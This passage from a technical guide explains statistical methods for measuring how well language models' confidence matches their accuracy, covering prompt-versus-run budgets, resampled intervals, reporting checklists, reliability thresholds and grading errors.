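|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt × 10 runs | 0.78 | 0.050 | No |
| 2 prompts × 5 runs | 0.86 | 0.036 | Yes |
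| 5 prompts × 2 runs | 0.92 | 0.023 | Yes |
| 8 prompts, two of them run twice | 0.94 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 10 prompts × 1 run | 0.95 | 0.016 | No |

Ten prompts with one run each give the most reliable average but don't separate run noise from the interaction. Five prompts with two runs each make the average slightly less reliable but estimate both well. The 95% intervals would be about 0.0100 ± 0.0011 for the interaction and 0.0125 ± 0.0007 for runs. The design with eight prompts is a good compromise if the evaluator is willing to fit a mixed model to an unbalanced table.

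Even ten prompts would give only a rough estimate of the variance of prompt averages. An estimate of 0.0025 would have an interval of about 0.0012 to 0.0083. An evaluator who cares about a fixed threshold should therefore favor more prompts over more runs.

Messing's results also suggest spending little on repeated runs. On MMLU, a plan that made every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same budget for more questions and prompts. On a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judge models instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

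### Intervals from whole items

The ten readings of an item share one answer and one mark, so they are not independent observations. The evaluator therefore draws 500 items at random with replacement, keeps each item's readings and mark together, and recomputes every score. Kim and Kang repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They use the same draws for both kinds of confidence they compare, which makes the interval for the difference more precise.

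Treating all 5,000 readings in the running example as independent would understate the standard error of mean confidence minus accuracy, giving 0.007 when the correct value is about 0.021.

The Brier score and mean confidence minus accuracy are simple averages over items, so Miller's formula also works for them. With $s_i$ for item $i$'s score, averaged over its readings, and $\bar s$ for the overall average,

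$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, their scores may be correlated. Miller's clustered standard error adds the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the same group $g$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{\substack{j\in g\\ j\ne i}}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)}$$

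For accuracy on DROP, a set of reading questions, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

Both formulas have limits in small evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals of the first kind are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. Grouped items also need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports that, for 100 mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. Resampling whole templates only partly corrected for this, since with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

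Extra readings barely narrow the interval for average overconfidence. In the running example, taking ten readings per item instead of one lowers the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.021, because most of the uncertainty comes from which items are in the sample and whether their answers are right. Doubling the items to 1,000, with one reading each, would lower it to 0.015.

Resampling items also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the two need different intervals. The same applies to prompts. With five prompts, the interval for mean confidence minus accuracy is about ±0.04 for those prompts and at least ±0.06 for all equivalent prompts.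 Adding items doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. When Messing scored 2,000 comparisons between chatbots with one judge and one prompt, the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

Chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise ECE. On 500 items, a perfectly calibrated model whose readings were spread like the averages in this example would have a ten-bin ECE of about 0.05. Resampling adds more chance variation, so the whole resampling interval can lie above the true value. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives valid intervals for a squared version of ECE, but they require the number of bins to be much larger than the fourth root of the number of items. The fourth root of 500 is about 4.7, so ten bins hardly meet this requirement.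 A simpler check is to redraw each item's right-or-wrong mark at random, using its confidence as the probability of being right, then recompute the ECE, and repeat both steps many times. If the observed ECE is within the usual range of these values, the data give no clear evidence of miscalibration.

### What to report

Here is a report for the design with five prompts and two runs, assuming the expected readings are calibrated. The five prompts have mean confidences of 0.44, 0.46, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.56, and accuracy is 0.50. The ECE, Brier score and AUROC are for a very large sample.

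| | One reading, all prompts | One reading, lowest to highest prompt | Mean of ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-item SD | 0.16 | 0.11 for each prompt | 0.06 |
| Relative reliability | 0.64 | 0.80 for each prompt | 0.92 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ECE | 0.080 | 0.072 to 0.087 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.233 to 0.236 | 0.213 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.68 for each prompt | 0.72 |
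| Items that cross 0.80 on a new measurement | 14% | 7% to 13% | 5% |
| Parse rate | 98.6% | 96.4% to 99.6% | 93% of items have all ten |

A real report would also give an interval for each score. The middle column describes repeated runs of one prompt, while the other two also account for changes in the prompt. Without the middle column, a reader would see a mean overconfidence of zero and miss that one prompt is overconfident by 0.06 and another underconfident by the same amount.

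A developer who uses one reading per answer can't substitute the last column for the first. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of models that rate users' states from text, found single-run reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.99 for several measures, but 0.999 or more for the mean of four runs. For some measures, single-run reliability was clearly lower in a newer Gemini model than in its predecessor, though the reliability of the mean was similar for both.

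The report should also describe how the evaluator obtained the numbers. Kim and Kang's checklist asks for:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answers
- the full text before the answer when token confidence is calculated, and the way the token probabilities are combined
- confirmation that the confidence and the mark refer to the model's own answer, or the source and exact text of any other answer
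- the rule for marking answers correct, and the answer format
- a ranking score such as AUROC next to ECE, with the ECE estimator and its bins
- paired intervals for any comparison

They also advise calling one kind of confidence better only if the intervals support it in both contexts compared. Their checklist is for comparisons of verbalized and token confidence and doesn't cover repeated readings. Kishore's checklist fills most of that gap. It adds every prompt wording, the evidence that the wordings are equivalent, the model version and access dates, the treatment of unusable replies, the variance components with intervals, and the sources of variation the evaluator treated as fixed.

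### Interpreting the combinations

The next step depends on reliability and calibration together. This table is for single readings:

| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliability** | Use single readings as probabilities, after checking with AUROC that they separate right from wrong answers. | Recalibrate on marked answers. More readings will not help. |
| **Low reliability** | Use single readings for totals, such as the expected number of errors. Average them for decisions on single items, then recalibrate the averages. | Average over prompts first, then measure calibration again and correct what remains. |

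In the bottom-left cell, the averages need recalibrating because averaging makes calibrated readings underconfident. In the bottom-right cell, the evaluator should compare the calibration slope with the reliability before calling the model overconfident. Crowded readings are an exception to the bottom row, because their within-item standard deviation may be too small to affect decisions at a fixed threshold.

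### Whether to set a reliability cut-off

Psychologists often require a reliability of at least 0.70 or 0.80. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) traces one widely used set of standards to the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, who recommended at least 0.70 for basic research and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, for important decisions. Other authors call a test-retest reliability between 0.40 and 0.75 good. The running example's 0.64 would be good by that standard but below Nunnally's minimum for basic research.

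Nunnally did not intend his reliability cut-offs to apply everywhere, and wrote that a satisfactory level depends on how people use the measure (quoted in *Assessing Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials for Autism Spectrum Disorder*). *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to use a cut-off of 0.80 or 0.90 to judge whether a test can measure individuals precisely, because that judgment requires the standard error of measurement. Here, the standard error of measurement is the within-item standard deviation. A single cut-off is even harder to defend for language models, since reliability also depends on the evaluator's mix of easy and hard questions.

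For decisions on single items, the evaluator can calculate how far apart two readings must be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Matheson gives the smallest detectable difference as

$$\sqrt{2}\times 1.96\times \text{within-item SD}$$

In the running example, this is 0.42 for single readings under different prompts, ignoring shifts in the prompt averages, and 0.16 for means of ten readings from the five-prompt design. A developer could therefore justify treating answers at 0.70 and 0.90 differently using the means, but not using single readings.

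Reliability hardly affects the estimate of average overconfidence. If the within-item variance in the running example were four times as large, reliability would fall from 0.64 to 0.31, but the standard error of mean confidence minus accuracy on 500 items would rise only from 0.022 to 0.024. The number of items, the shifts between prompts and the quality of the marks matter much more.

Ranking models depends on the size of the difference between them. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, since both usually find the same questions hard. The number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$ is

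$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences, including noise, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. If the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a Brier difference of 0.02 takes about 440 items. This calculation doesn't include changes of prompt, so the evaluator should also check whether the ranking is the same under each one.

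### Errors in the marks

Repeated confidence readings can't reveal a grading error, because every reading of an item is compared with the same grade. When Meyer and colleagues checked apparent errors, they found that automatic matching had graded some correct answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" where the dataset had "James Hazell". Correcting these grades and dropping one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5.

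They report that the corrections substantially improved apparent calibration, but not for every reading. On the 99 remaining questions, DeepSeek's mean confidence in a separate call was 0.776, which was 0.09 below its accuracy with the original marks and 0.13 below it with the corrected ones. The gap widened because the corrections raised measured accuracy, which makes overconfident readings look better but underconfident ones look worse.

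The Brier score is very sensitive to marking errors. Marking a right answer wrong adds $2c-1$ to the squared difference between its confidence $c$ and its mark. If DeepSeek had given each of its four wrongly marked answers a confidence of 0.95, the errors would have added 0.036 to its Brier score, which was only 0.042 after the audit.

However, their audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it could raise accuracy but never lower it. Checking a random sample that includes answers marked right as well as wrong would avoid this bias. Xia and colleagues had two people and a second model judge a sample of 200 cases that GPT-4o had already judged. All four agreed closely on correctness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.814 (1 is perfect agreement), although judges can also agree on a wrong mark. An automatic judge can be much worse on other tasks. When Meyer and colleagues checked 20 biographical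 claims that Claude had labeled as contradicted by Wikipedia, they changed 15 of the labels.

Random errors in the marks also flatten the calibration curve. Suppose the marker recognizes a share $q_1$ of right answers and a share $q_0$ of wrong ones. A group of answers with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$\hat a = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,a$$

With $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$, the slope is multiplied by 0.85, so calibrated readings look too extreme. Noise in the confidence readings has a similar effect, but averaging more readings will not remove the factor of 0.85.

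An evaluator who knows the two rates can solve the formula for $a$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for overall accuracy. A measured accuracy of 0.70 becomes (0.70 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 0.76. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If $q_0+q_1-1$ were only 0.15, an error of 0.02 in measured accuracy would become an error of 0.13 in corrected accuracy.

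Correcting a calibration curve also requires the marking error rates at each confidence level, which may differ from the overall rates. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects binned calibration error using an estimate of the average error rate in each bin, without identifying which marks are wrong.

The marking rule can change the result even when the marker applies it perfectly. Kim and Kang first accepted answers that contained the reference or were contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy on three datasets fell from 0.493 to 0.387. The difference in ECE between verbalized and token confidence changed by 0.181 on average when token confidence came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the full prompt. With the full prompt, both kinds of confidence were above accuracy, so the drop in accuracy raised both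 ECEs by about the same amount.

### Cost, pilots and fixed prompts

Requiring ten readings per item could discourage evaluators from measuring calibration at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard calibration scores need only one confidence value and one mark per example, which most benchmarks already provide. This is a good reason not to require the full design everywhere, because a calibration result from one reading per item is much better than none.

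A pilot takes much less compute. With 100 items, five prompts and two runs, it needs 1,000 readings, each of which can be a short reply because the answers are fixed. In the running example, the estimated reliability would have a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.71, which is precise enough to choose a design. Messing likewise found that a small pilot gave the same general guidance as a full run eight times its size.

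The evaluator can stop repeating readings after the pilot if it shows that noise can't change the conclusion. With a within-item standard deviation of 0.02, noise can add at most about 0.016 to the ECE, so one reading for each remaining item is enough. With the running example's 0.15, the evaluator needs more readings. The pilot subset must be a random sample of the full set, and it should include enough items of each important kind, because noise can differ a lot between topics.

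Testing one fixed prompt is appropriate when a product will always use that prompt. The evaluator can then repeat runs of that prompt without testing other wordings. Kim and Kang likewise advise setting thresholds in the context where the confidence will be used. A fixed prompt also works for testing whether a new version of a model has changed. Results from one prompt don't support a general claim that a model is well calibrated, and Lin's workflow similarly requires more evidence for broader claims.

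A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best score should test it again on new items. If five prompts were equally good and each one's measured ECE varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest ECE would be about 0.012 too low on average.
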